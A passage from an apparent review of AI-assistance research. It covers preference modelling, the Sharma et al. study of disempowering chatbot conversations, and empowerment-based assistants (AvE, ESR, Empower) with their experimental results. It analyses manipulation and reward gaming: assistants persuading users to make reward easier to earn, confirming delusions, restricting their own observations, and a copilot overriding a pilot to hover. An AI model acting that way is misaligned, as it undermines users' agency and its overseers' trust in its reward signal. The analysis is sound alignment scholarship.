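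No ordinary reward function can represent such a *preferential gap*, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. An assistant that assigns numbers anyway may steer the person towards one country before they have formed a preference. One alternative is to give each option an interval instead of a single number. If X is worth between 4 and 6 and Y between 3 and 5, the intervals overlap, so the assistant leaves the two unranked and can tell the person that the choice is hard. Another alternative is to score each option separately on each value at stake.

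Decision theorists have objected that people with gaps in their preferences can be exploited. Someone who can't rank A and B might swap A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite recent work showing that people can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. This answers the objection well, and it means an assistant needn't treat a gap as a mistake to correct.

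Preferences also vary with context. People readily trade quality against price when buying groceries but may refuse to when choosing a school. A designer can represent this with a reward function R(s, c), where c is the current context or instruction. But an assistant that maximizes the sum of these rewards over time has an incentive to create contexts where reward is easy to earn, for example by persuading the person to give it simpler instructions. This is the same problem as with real-time reward, with c in place of θ.

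Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the assistant should compare only plans in which the same contexts occur at the same times. If the person's preferences are the context in the example, the assistant delivers X to an unpersuaded person and Y to a persuaded one, and has no preference between persuading and not persuading. This removes the incentive to persuade but provides no reason to refrain. They add that it is unclear how to build such preferences into AI systems at scale.

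### Norms for the role of an assistant

More broadly, they propose that we stop treating preferences as the target. A narrow tool can still maximise a reward function for its task, but a general assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people it affects should negotiate (a later section covers conflicts between those people). When Alice asks for fast food, for example, such a standard might require the assistant to remind her of her earlier request and then do as she says, so it wouldn't need to calculate whether her earlier or current preference matters more.

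This plausibly describes how good human assistants behave, but it isn't yet a formal definition. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point to deontic logic, which formalises reasoning about duties, and to argumentation frameworks, which determine which arguments survive the objections to them. Combining these with probability, decision theory and machine learning remains an open problem. A norm against manipulation would also need a definition of manipulation that separates Bob's case from Diana's. The proposal does make the task smaller, since a standard for one role needs to cover much less than everything a person values.

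### Approval is not the same as preference

Developers usually train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. A rating reflects someone's judgement after reading the answer, so Carroll and colleagues compare this training to final reward. In the example, a persuaded person who receives Y rates the result at 10, while an unpersuaded person who receives X rates it at 5. Training on ratings therefore favours persuasion, although the person who made the request wanted X. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes more generally that satisfying expressed preferences doesn't show whether a system respects people's agency or gets their agreement by changing what they want.

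Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They call an interaction disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less authentically their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. This differs from the information-theoretic empowerment in the next section, which avoids choosing between a person's preferences by measuring what they can do. A single conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so the study mainly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, such as when Claude confirms a delusion or a user hands over moral judgements or personal decisions.

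One language model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. In a validation test, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The severe cases were rare:

- Severe potential for distorted beliefs occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above 1 in 10,000.
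- Moderate or severe potential of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.
- Signs that someone had actually adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of actions that conflicted with their values in 0.018%. Some users sent romantic or family messages that the chatbot had drafted, then said things like "it wasn't me".

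The last two figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to the same conversation to say so.

Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average, for all three kinds. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average when their value judgements or actions had gone against their values.

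We would expect this pattern if people approve of harmful help until they notice the harm. But part of it comes from the method, because the researchers often identified distorted judgements and actions by the user's expressions of regret. The raters also chose to give feedback, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer to the same message. The data show that approval and disempowerment can occur together, but not that the disempowering part of an answer caused the approval.

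Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people prefer and supplies the reward in training. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, sampled 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to pick the best from larger and larger groups. If the model scored disempowering answers higher, as the thumbs-up data suggest, their share should have risen as the groups grew, but it barely changed. This preference model, which its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, neither strongly encouraged disempowerment nor reliably discouraged it.

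## Empowerment: how far the person's actions control what happens

An assistant that serves preferences has to choose between the ones a person has now, the ones they had before and the ones it might give them. Empowerment avoids this choice because its formula contains no preferences. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) for a different purpose. They wanted artificial agents to recognise good situations without a new reward function for every task. They noted that Othello players do well to seek positions with many available moves, and that money and social status are useful for similar reasons. They summarised the principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." In *Empowerment* (2013), Salge, Glackin and Polani point out that most people would rather own a corkscrew even when they have no bottle to open.

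The definition treats the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a sequence of n actions into it and receives whatever it senses n steps later. Empowerment is the *capacity* of this channel, which is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the actions could produce:

E(s) = max_p(a) I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the current state, A is the sequence of actions, p(a) is the probability of choosing sequence a, and S′ is what the agent senses at the end. In Du and colleagues' application to assistance, A is the person's sequence of actions and S′ is the resulting state.

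Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the person could do rather than what they actually do. If someone always leaves a lamp on, the mutual information between their actions and the lamp's state is 0, but their empowerment is still 1 bit as long as the switch works. If a person has a hundred possible actions that all lead to the same result, their empowerment is 0.

*Empowerment*, another 2005 paper, by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, counts only control that the agent can perceive. Being able to make a particular neuron in their brain fire adds nothing to someone's empowerment if they never notice any effect. *Active Inference* (2026) makes a related distinction between objective empowerment, which depends on how the world really works, and subjective empowerment, which depends on how the agent believes it works. An assistant that quietly opens a door behind someone raises their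 objective empowerment at once, but their subjective empowerment stays the same until they notice.

### Counting reachable states

If every action has a certain outcome, the formula becomes a count. Knowing the actions leaves no uncertainty about the final state, so the mutual information equals the entropy of the final state. This entropy is greatest when the agent reaches every possible final state equally often, and it is then the logarithm of their number:

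E(s) = log₂ (number of distinguishable states the agent can reach).

Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions or stay put. In five steps it has 3,125 sequences of actions but can reach only 61 squares, so its empowerment is log₂ 61, or 5.93 bits. A fixed box blocks some paths, which slightly lowers the empowerment of an agent next to it, to 5.86 bits at worst. If the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. In a maze, squares with high ten-step empowerment tended to have the shortest average distance to all other squares. The researchers also suggest that empowerment is a natural way to represent danger, because a dead agent's actions all have the same effect and its empowerment is therefore 0.

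Suppose the person in the corridor has time to walk into any open room or stay where they are, and that the corridor counts as a state.

| Assistant's action | Where the person can end up | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| NOTHING | Corridor | 0 bits |
| CARRY | Room 1 | 0 bits |
| OPEN ONE | Corridor or room 1 | 1 bit |
| OPEN THREE | Corridor or room 2, 3 or 4 | 2 bits |
| ASK | Depends on the answer | 1 or 2 bits |

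OPEN ONE and CARRY tie in the assistance game, but OPEN ONE gives the person more empowerment because only it lets them choose where to be.

But the same table ranks CARRY no higher than NOTHING, even for a person who wants room 1, and it ranks OPEN THREE highest whatever the person does. After the person's first step left, OPEN THREE lets them reach the room they want only three times in ten, compared with seven in ten for OPEN ONE. More steps to the left wouldn't change the assistant's choice. An assistant that maximises empowerment also wouldn't ask what the person wants, because no answer could lead to more than 2 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues warn more generally that an algorithm that maximises empowerment won't seek out a goal state that has low empowerment.

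### Computing the capacity when outcomes are uncertain

Counting reachable states overstates control when actions can fail. Suppose the assistant opens the door to room 1, but the door sticks, so the person has one attempt to walk through and a 50% chance of getting in. They can still end up in two places, but their empowerment is 0.32 bits instead of 1.

The standard way to find this number is the *Blahut–Arimoto algorithm*:

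1. Give every sequence of actions the same probability.
2. For each sequence a, calculate d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], where the sum covers all outcomes s′. This measures how much the outcomes of a differ from the average outcomes.
3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by 2^d(a), then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the average of d(a) stops changing. That average is the capacity.

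With the sticky door, the algorithm starts with the person staying or walking with probability 0.5 each, so the person ends up in the corridor 75% of the time. Staying has d = 0.42 and walking has d = 0.21, so the algorithm lowers the probability of walking to 0.46. This probability eventually settles at 0.4, where both actions have d = 0.32.

This is easy with two actions, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. Five actions over ten steps give almost ten million sequences, and the algorithm needs the probability of every outcome of each one. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute". In the formula above, the agent also fixes the whole sequence in advance. Letting it react to what happens along the way can raise the value but needs more computation.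 Salge and colleagues expected the difference to be small in most situations.

Researchers therefore usually approximate. The simplest method is *sampling*, which simulates some random sequences and counts the different states they reach. Too few samples miss some of the states. A *variational* method instead trains a model q to guess the actions from the final state, and uses the bound

I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(A | S′)].

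If the model guesses perfectly, the last term is 0 and the bound is exact. If it guesses poorly, the bound underestimates the person's empowerment. For continuous movement, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) approximates the effect of the actions as linear, adds random noise so that the capacity is finite, and limits the total strength of the actions. A method called water-filling then finds the capacity by assigning more of that strength to the directions in which actions have the most effect.

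An assistant in training needs an estimate of the person's empowerment in every state it visits, and a person taking part in the training can't wait long for each estimate. Du and colleagues judged the existing methods too slow for this.

### Companions in games

Before anyone tested empowerment as a way of helping real people, game researchers used it to control a player's companion. In 2016, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton, in *Intrinsically Motivated General Companion NPCs via Coupled Empowerment Maximisation*, built a simple dungeon game in which the companion scores each of its actions by

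0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.3 × the companion's influence on what the player senses + 0.2 × the companion's own empowerment.

The second term keeps the companion close enough to be useful, and the third gives it an incentive to stay alive. The researchers found the weights by experiment.

In one scene, an enemy is about to shoot the player. Death would reduce the player's empowerment to 0, so the companion gets a high score for facing the enemy at close range, ready to shoot, or for stepping into the line of fire. It gets a lower score for facing the player, because it could then shoot the player by mistake or on purpose. The companion had no programmed rule about protecting allies. The evidence is qualitative, since Guckelsberger and colleagues designed the scenes and described what the companion did in them.

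*New And Surprising Ways To Be Mean* (2018) explains that this should work in any game where progress towards the goal also gives the player more options, for instance through better weapons. It also shows that a small change turns an assistant into an adversary, because a character that minimises the player's empowerment makes a good opponent.

Salge and Polani proposed in 2017 that empowerment could replace the three laws of robotics. According to Du and colleagues, Salge and Polani's version uses the person's influence on the robot instead of the companion's influence on the person. This gives a robot a reason to stay responsive to the person as well as to protect them.

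### The AvE assistant

In *AvE*, short for "assistance via empowerment", Du and colleagues turned the idea into a reward for training assistants. The assistant maximises the discounted sum of

R(s_a, s_h) = R_original(s_a, s_h) + c_emp · E(s_h),

where s_a and s_h are the states of the assistant and the person. R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions. E(s_h) is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and the coefficient c_emp sets how much that estimate counts.

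Du and colleagues replace empowerment with a *variance proxy*, which is faster to estimate. They simulate several random action sequences from the current state and measure how widely the final states are spread. The proxy is based on the identity I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A). If the noise is small and equally strong everywhere, H(S′ | A) is the same for every starting state, so a state with more varied outcomes should also have higher empowerment.

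The proxy can be wrong when these assumptions fail. Someone slipping on ice may end up in many different places without controlling which. The proxy can also be wrong because one distant option can produce more spread than several close ones. In the corridor, suppose room 1 is 10 metres to the person's left and the other rooms are 2, 3 and 4 metres to their right. If the simulations end equally often in every place the person can reach, the variance is 25 after OPEN ONE and 2.2 after OPEN THREE. An assistant using the proxy would choose OPEN ONE, although exact empowerment is higher after OPEN THREE. Du and colleagues present the proxy as a practical shortcut and leave a rigorous study of it to future work.

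### Goal inference and empowerment on a grid

Their first experiment, on the grid of heavy blocks described earlier, compares empowerment with goal inference. Either two blocks trap the simulated person in a corner, or four trap them in the centre. The grid is small enough that Du and colleagues could estimate empowerment without the proxy. They sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of different final positions of the person and the blocks. Each entry below gives the success rate over 100 trials, followed by the average number of steps in the successful ones.

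| Assistant | Person in the corner | Person in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.1 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 | 55%, 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90%, 4.35 | 50%, 2.27 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.8 |
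| Maximises the variance proxy | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |

Empowerment always worked, but when the person was in the centre it took almost twice as long as goal inference with a good list of candidates. That delay is reasonable for an assistant that has no information about which way the person wants to go. The average of 2.27 steps in the fourth row is low only because it leaves out the half of the trials that never finished.

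Goal inference failed when the assistant pushed a block onto the goal and the person waited beside the block until the trial timed out after 1,000 steps. The empowerment assistant avoids this failure because a block next to the person keeps them from entering that square, so moving the block away raises their empowerment. Du and colleagues suggest a hybrid that switches to empowerment when goal inference gets stuck.

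The 55% figure fairly illustrates what can happen when the true goal is missing from the list. The 50% figure is weaker evidence against goal inference as an approach, because the true goal was on the list. A better model of the human would treat waiting beside a block as strong evidence that the goal is underneath it, and Bayes' rule could then identify the goal.

### Landing a spacecraft with a copilot

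The second experiment used *Lunar Lander*, a difficult computer game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land between two flags. A copilot receives the player's command and can replace it. It also receives the lander's position and motion and the player's last 20 commands, but not the location of the flags. Du and colleagues trained one copilot with a reward for landing at the goal and another with the same reward plus the variance proxy, which they calculated from ten random simulations at each state. They tried coefficients for the proxy from 0.00001 to 10, and 0.001 worked best.

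The first tests used simulated pilots, each a flawed version of an expert program that by itself landed successfully 58.2% of the time. The table shows the percentage of successful landings.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
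| Steers left and right but never uses the main thruster | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

The pilot that took wrong actions gained the most. It had done worse with the ordinary copilot than alone. A steadier lander gives the pilot more time to recover from a mistake. The change made no real difference to the pilot that repeated its actions.

Twenty people then played 25 practice games each, followed by 50 games with each copilot. The players did not know how the copilots differed, and the copilots continued to learn during these games. Du and colleagues varied which copilot came first, so that players' improvement with practice would not favour either one. People landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other, a highly significant difference. The empowerment copilot had learned to slow and steady the lander, whereas the other sometimes took over and flew away from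 the goal.

This is good evidence that adding the proxy to an ordinary reward helps. It doesn't show how well empowerment works alone, because both copilots also earned a reward for landing at the goal. The proxy measures how far the lander could travel under random commands, and it doesn't separate the player's control from the copilot's.

The survey results on control are weaker than the landing results. Participants rated their control over the lander at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other copilot, but the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of questions. The only significant difference was that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. Some comments suggested that the extra stability came with less control over the side thrusters.

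There is other evidence that people care about control for its own sake. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. *SAPS* (2026) describes a study of assisted robot control with 17 participants, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. Some participants preferred to keep control even when this meant doing worse at the task.

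### Why the copilot can refuse to land

When the empowerment coefficient was too large, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This is probably because random commands can take a steady lander in mid-air to many different places, while a lander near the ground soon hits the surface and stops. Landing therefore lowers the empowerment term, and a large enough coefficient makes this loss outweigh the reward for landing. Salge and colleagues had warned about this kind of goal, a state with low empowerment.

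A small coefficient can be useful for the same reason that a large one is harmful. In the corridor, suppose the assistant adds c times the person's empowerment to the expected reward from the assistance game. After two steps left, room 1 has a probability of 0.94, and the scores are:

- OPEN ONE: 0.94 + c
- CARRY: 0.94
- OPEN THREE: 0.06 + 2c
- ASK: 0.80 + 1.06c

For any c between 0 and about 0.88, the assistant chooses OPEN ONE. It opens the door the person probably wants instead of carrying them. Above 0.88 it chooses OPEN THREE, the corridor's equivalent of hovering. The designer still has to decide how much reward one bit of empowerment is worth, and the best value will vary between tasks.

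### What later work found

*AvE* has not scaled well. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* repeated the grid experiment with more blocks. With two blocks, *AvE* did as well as the paper's own method and learned faster, but with more blocks it did worse than an assistant that acted at random. The paper also tested *AvE* in the cooking game *Overcooked*, partnered with a program that imitated human players. *AvE* scored 37, 5.7 and 5.1 in three kitchens, while a random assistant scored 59, 6.0 and 69. These results are stronger evidence against estimating empowerment from random simulations than against empowerment itself. Random actions in a kitchen rarely produce a finished dish, so the spread of their outcomes is probably a poor measure of what a cook could achieve.

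Goal inference has also improved since 2020, which weakens one argument for abandoning it. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), a robot no longer needs a fixed list of goals. It keeps a set of guesses about what the person is trying to do, revises the set as they steer, and generates code to help with new goals. This addresses the problem of missing goals, which trapped the assistant on the grid, but the right goal still has to be among the robot's guesses at some point.

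A more basic objection is that channel capacity counts every distinguishable outcome equally. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that channel capacity doesn't account for the limits on people's rationality or whether they can attain their goals. By this measure, a sequence of twenty keystrokes that nobody would discover adds as much to someone's empowerment as an obvious button with an equally distinct effect.

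*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which maximising empowerment stops a person from reaching any of their goals. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot policy lets them reach any of the goals. The other blocks all four but gives the person a board with seven switches that affect nothing else. At each step they can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the helpful policy, they can go to one of four goals at one of three times, or never go, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore gives the person the useless board. The board also scores higher if only final states are counted, by 6 bits to 2.3.

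The gap between the policies can grow without limit as the designer adds switches. But a person who simply pursues their goal has no reason to touch the board. The idea behind effective empowerment is to measure the mutual information for the way such a person actually behaves. If the four goals are equally likely, the board then gives 0 bits and the helpful policy gives 2.

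## Training assistants to raise effective empowerment

*Effective empowerment* replaces the maximum in the formula for empowerment with the person's actual behaviour. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines it as a sum over time:

E = E[ Σₜ γᵗ I(aₜ^H; s⁺ | sₜ) ].

Here aₜ^H is the person's action at time t, and s⁺ is a state a random number of steps later, with each extra step less likely by a factor γ. Because of the sum over time, the assistant also gains by helping the person reach situations where their later actions will matter.

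Effective empowerment is much easier to estimate than empowerment. It can be estimated from recordings of play, which already pair actions with the states that followed, without searching through all possible behaviours or modelling what the person wants. The assistant only needs to see the person's actions. The drawback is that the measure doesn't count options the person never uses. This excludes the board of useless switches, but also a fire exit that nobody has used yet.

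In the corridor, suppose the person walks into the room they want if it is open and otherwise stays where they are. Counting a single choice without discounting gives these values in bits:

| Assistant's action | Empowerment | Effective, all rooms equally likely | Effective, after two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTHING | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CARRY | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OPEN ONE | 1 | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| OPEN THREE | 2 | 2 | 0.41 |
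| ASK | 1 or 2 | 2 | 0.41 |

ASK scores well in the last two columns because the person's answer is an action that determines where they end up. After the person takes two steps left, room 1 has a probability of 0.94, and all the effective scores fall because the person's next move has become easy to predict. If that move were certain, every effective score would be 0. OPEN ONE therefore loses its advantage over CARRY as the assistant becomes surer that the person wants room 1. OPEN THREE still scores higher than OPEN ONE, although it now opens the wrong door 94% of the time.

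### Learning the log-ratio from observed play

Mutual information is an average of log-ratios,

log [ P(s⁺ | s, a^H) / P(s⁺ | s) ],

which compare the probability of a future state given the person's action with its probability before the action. After OPEN ONE, with all rooms equally likely, entering room 1 has a log-ratio of log₂(1/0.25) = 2 and staying has log₂(1/0.75) = 0.42. The person enters a quarter of the time, so the average is 0.81.

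In a larger world, nobody can list these probabilities. The paper's algorithm, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), learns the log-ratios with neural networks that turn their inputs into lists of numbers, called representations:

- φ(s, a^R, a^H) represents the current state together with the assistant's action and the person's action;
- φ′(s, a^R) represents the same situation without the person's action;
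- ψ(g) represents a possible future state g.

Training is a matching exercise. The algorithm takes a batch of recorded situations, each paired with a state that really followed it. The inner product of φ and ψ scores how well a situation and a future state go together, and a *contrastive loss* pushes the score of each true pair above the scores of mismatched pairs from the same batch. The algorithm trains φ′ and ψ in the same way. To pick out the true future, the networks have to learn how much more likely it is after this situation than in general. At convergence, apart from constants,

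φ(s, a^R, a^H) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a^R, a^H) / P(g) ],

φ′(s, a^R) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a^R) / P(g) ].

Subtracting the second from the first cancels P(g) and leaves the log-ratio for the person's action. This difference becomes the assistant's reward:

r = (φ(s, a^R, a^H) − φ′(s, a^R)) · ψ(g).

The algorithm then repeatedly records the person and the assistant acting together, updates the representations, and updates the assistant's policy by reinforcement learning on r. Leaving the assistant's action out of the representations made learning worse, especially on grids with many blocks. An assistant that considered only the immediate reward also did far worse than one that used γ = 0.9.

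### Results on blocks and in kitchens

The paper tested ESR on the grid of heavy blocks and in the *Overcooked* kitchens, the two settings where *AvE* failed to scale. On grids with 5, 7 and 10 blocks, ESR earned significantly more reward than *AvE*. Goal inference and an assistant that inferred a reward function also failed on these grids.

In the kitchens, the assistant carries ingredients and dishes for the simulated cook. The average scores were:

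| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

The random assistant is the most informative comparison. ESR beat it by 21% to 40%, so ESR helped without any information about the recipe or the score. ESR's lead over reward inference is weaker evidence about inferring goals in general, because the reward-inference assistant scored about the same as the random one in two kitchens and much worse in the third.

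In Coordination Ring, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot, and then to add another onion to the same pot. A second pot was nearly full, and filling it might have produced a soup sooner, but following the cook made the cook's action matter more, which is what ESR rewards.

All the people in these experiments were simulated. The paper also warns that an assistant might raise its score by restricting its own observations, if it can, and that empowerment can conflict with a person's goal. For example, having a child leaves a family with fewer options for holidays, but an assistant shouldn't discourage them from having one.

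### When mutual information equals the largest divergence

The paper illustrates its objective geometrically. Each of the person's actions leads to a probability distribution over future states, and the paper equates mutual information with the distance from the average distribution to the farthest one:

I(a; s⁺ | s) = max_a D_KL( P(s⁺ | s, a) ‖ P(s⁺ | s) ).

D_KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log-ratio between two distributions. Mutual information is the average of the actions' divergences, weighted by how often the person takes each one. The equation holds if the person chooses actions with the probabilities that maximise mutual information. Every action they use then has the same divergence, and no unused action has a larger one.

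After OPEN ONE, entering room 1 has a divergence of 2 and staying has 0.42. The larger divergence is 2, but the mutual information is 0.81. If the person entered half the time, both divergences and the mutual information would be 1. Earlier, the paper mentions maximising mutual information, but it doesn't state this as a condition of the equation.

This matters because people don't choose their actions to maximise mutual information, which was the reason for the new definition. An assistant that widens the range of futures within someone's reach increases their original empowerment. It increases their effective empowerment only if they use the new options. (A later section covers the paper's theorem that links effective empowerment to reward.)

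### Finishing what the person would have typed anyway

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) apply effective empowerment to assistants that suggest code as someone types. Such suggestions often start well but go on to include something the programmer didn't want. Ellis and colleagues train an assistant to stop before that point.

Their argument starts from the programmer's next token. The mutual information between this token and the future text is

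I(next; future | text) = H(next | text) − H(next | future, text) ≤ H(next | text).

If almost everyone would type the same token next, the entropy of the next token is close to 0, so typing it gives the programmer almost no effective empowerment. The assistant should therefore write the predictable parts and return control to the programmer when there is a real choice to make.

Their method, Empower, creates training examples from finished programs. It cuts a program at a random point and finds the longest stretch of the remaining text that satisfies

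−log π̂(next i tokens | text so far) < η.

Here π̂ is a language model, and η is a threshold. The condition requires the model to give the whole stretch a probability above 2^(−η). Suppose someone has typed "for i in", and the program continues with four tokens that spell "range(n):". If the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.9 and 0.97, the stretch has a probability of 0.82. Adding the first token of the next line, with a probability of 0.3, would lower the total to 0.25. With η = 0.32, the total must exceed about 0.80, so the training example ends after "range(n):".

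Fine-tuning then teaches the assistant to produce these stretches and stop. The method needs no ratings, because each example is text that the author wrote. The model π̂ is not given the programming problem, so it can predict text only from the code so far. In the experiments, however, the "human" programs were 4,138 attempted solutions by the language model Gemma-3-27B-it, and Ellis and colleagues did not remove the incorrect ones.

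The link to effective empowerment depends on several simplifications:

- Ellis and colleagues set γ to 0, so the measure covers only the immediate effect of the next token and ignores how the token shapes the rest of the program.
- The entropy is an upper bound. A low value guarantees low effective empowerment, but a high value doesn't guarantee that the programmer has reached an important decision.
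- A language model stands in for the programmer, whose real probabilities nobody knows.
- The method estimates entropy from a single example. If a programmer types one token 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the entropy is 0.47 bits, but the estimate is 0.15 for the common token and 3.32 for the rare one.

The bound is exact for the next state, because that state's text includes the new token and so reveals it completely. But the measure is then just the programmer's unpredictability, so someone hitting keys at random would get a very high score.

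### Simulated programmers

Ellis and colleagues first tested Empower on 554 competition problems with a language model as the programmer. In each round, the assistant suggested code, and the programmer accepted or rejected it and then wrote up to ten tokens. The alternatives included assistants fine-tuned on stretches of 10, 20 or a random number of tokens. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, with standard errors of about one to two points.

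| Programmer | Assistant | Empower | Best other fine-tuning | Untrained | Untrained, at most 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 17.6 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 17.8 | 10.1 | 9.2 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 17.0 | 10.1 | 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 28.2 | 11.2 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 21.8 | 16.7 | 18.3 | 19.8 |
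| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 24.9 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 17.4 |

Empower came first in every row, though its lead with Qwen3-8B and the Llama programmer is within the margin of error. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, which is more than these results support. The average improvement over fine-tuning on 20 tokens is 117% for the Gemma programmer and 98% for the Llama programmer.

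Empower's advantage doesn't come only from keeping suggestions short. The Llama programmer solved more problems with Empower than with untrained assistants limited to ten tokens, even though it accepted only 32% to 49% of Empower's suggestions and 54% to 60% of the untrained assistants'. Empower also scored highest on a measure by Ellis and colleagues that gives a correct program less credit the more the programmer had to read and write.

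The tables don't include results for a programmer working alone. Bad suggestions can make a programmer fail a problem it would have solved alone, so the results don't show how much of Empower's lead comes from helping and how much comes from doing less damage.

### The study with 18 people

Ellis and colleagues then compared Empower with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens, both based on Llama-3.1-8B. Each of 18 participants worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

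Fourteen participants (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more, with a p-value of 0.015 on a one-sided test. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which was not a significant difference. The logs showed these averages:

| Measure | Empower | Untrained, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
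| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

The differences in acceptance and deletion were significant. Participants clearly preferred the assistant that interrupted less, but not necessarily because it left the important decisions to them. The other assistant's suggestions were almost twice as long, and any method that made suggestions shorter and rarer might have had a similar effect. Ellis and colleagues don't report whether participants solved more of the problem with Empower.

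Based on a pilot, the study used η = 4 instead of 0.32. This allows stretches of text with a combined probability as low as 1 in 16. Twelve tokens with a probability of 0.8 each would qualify, so the assistant learned to finish some text that was far from certain.

### Whether finishing predictable text increases control

An assistant that writes predictable text can raise a programmer's effective empowerment in a limited sense. Suppose a program has 80 completely predictable tokens and 20 that each require a 2-bit choice. Working alone, the programmer makes 40 bits of choices in 100 actions. If the assistant writes the predictable tokens, the programmer makes the same 40 bits of choices in 20 actions. The assistant doesn't give them more control over this program, but they finish it sooner and can start another.

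This argument assumes that the predictable steps don't matter much, but entropy doesn't measure how much they matter. Suppose a computer asks for confirmation before deleting files, and the person says yes 99 times in 100, so the answer has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could notice when someone would predictably take an action and take it for them. Such an assistant would confirm every deletion, including the one the person would have stopped. An off-switch has the same problem, since a person who almost never presses it gets almost no effective empowerment from it.

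Empower's rule can also favour carrying the person in the corridor. With η = 0.32, an assistant that is 70% sure of room 1 lets the person walk. After the person takes a second step left, the assistant is 94% sure and carries them the rest of the way, as in CARRY but without shutting the door. In a code editor this does little harm, because the programmer can reject or delete a suggestion. But the editor provides that protection, and the training objective gives the assistant no reason to preserve it.

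A related problem is that mutual information doesn't depend on whether people get what they want. OPEN THREE and ASK have the same effective empowerment in the corridor, although ASK gets everyone to their room and OPEN THREE leaves anyone who wants room 1 outside. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give a more extreme example with two goals. One interface gives people the outcome they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails, so the outcome carries 0.9 bits of information about the goal. Swapping the two outcomes leaves the information at 0.9 bits, but then nobody gets what they want.

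People could learn to use the swapped interface, as they could a keyboard with rearranged keys, and their success would then rise from 0% to 90% while the mutual information stayed the same. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe earlier work on assistive interfaces that tried to solve this problem by assuming that people give more erratic commands when an interface is unintuitive. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prefer instead to measure whether people attain their goals, which doesn't require that assumption.

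### Measuring the empowerment of language-model agents

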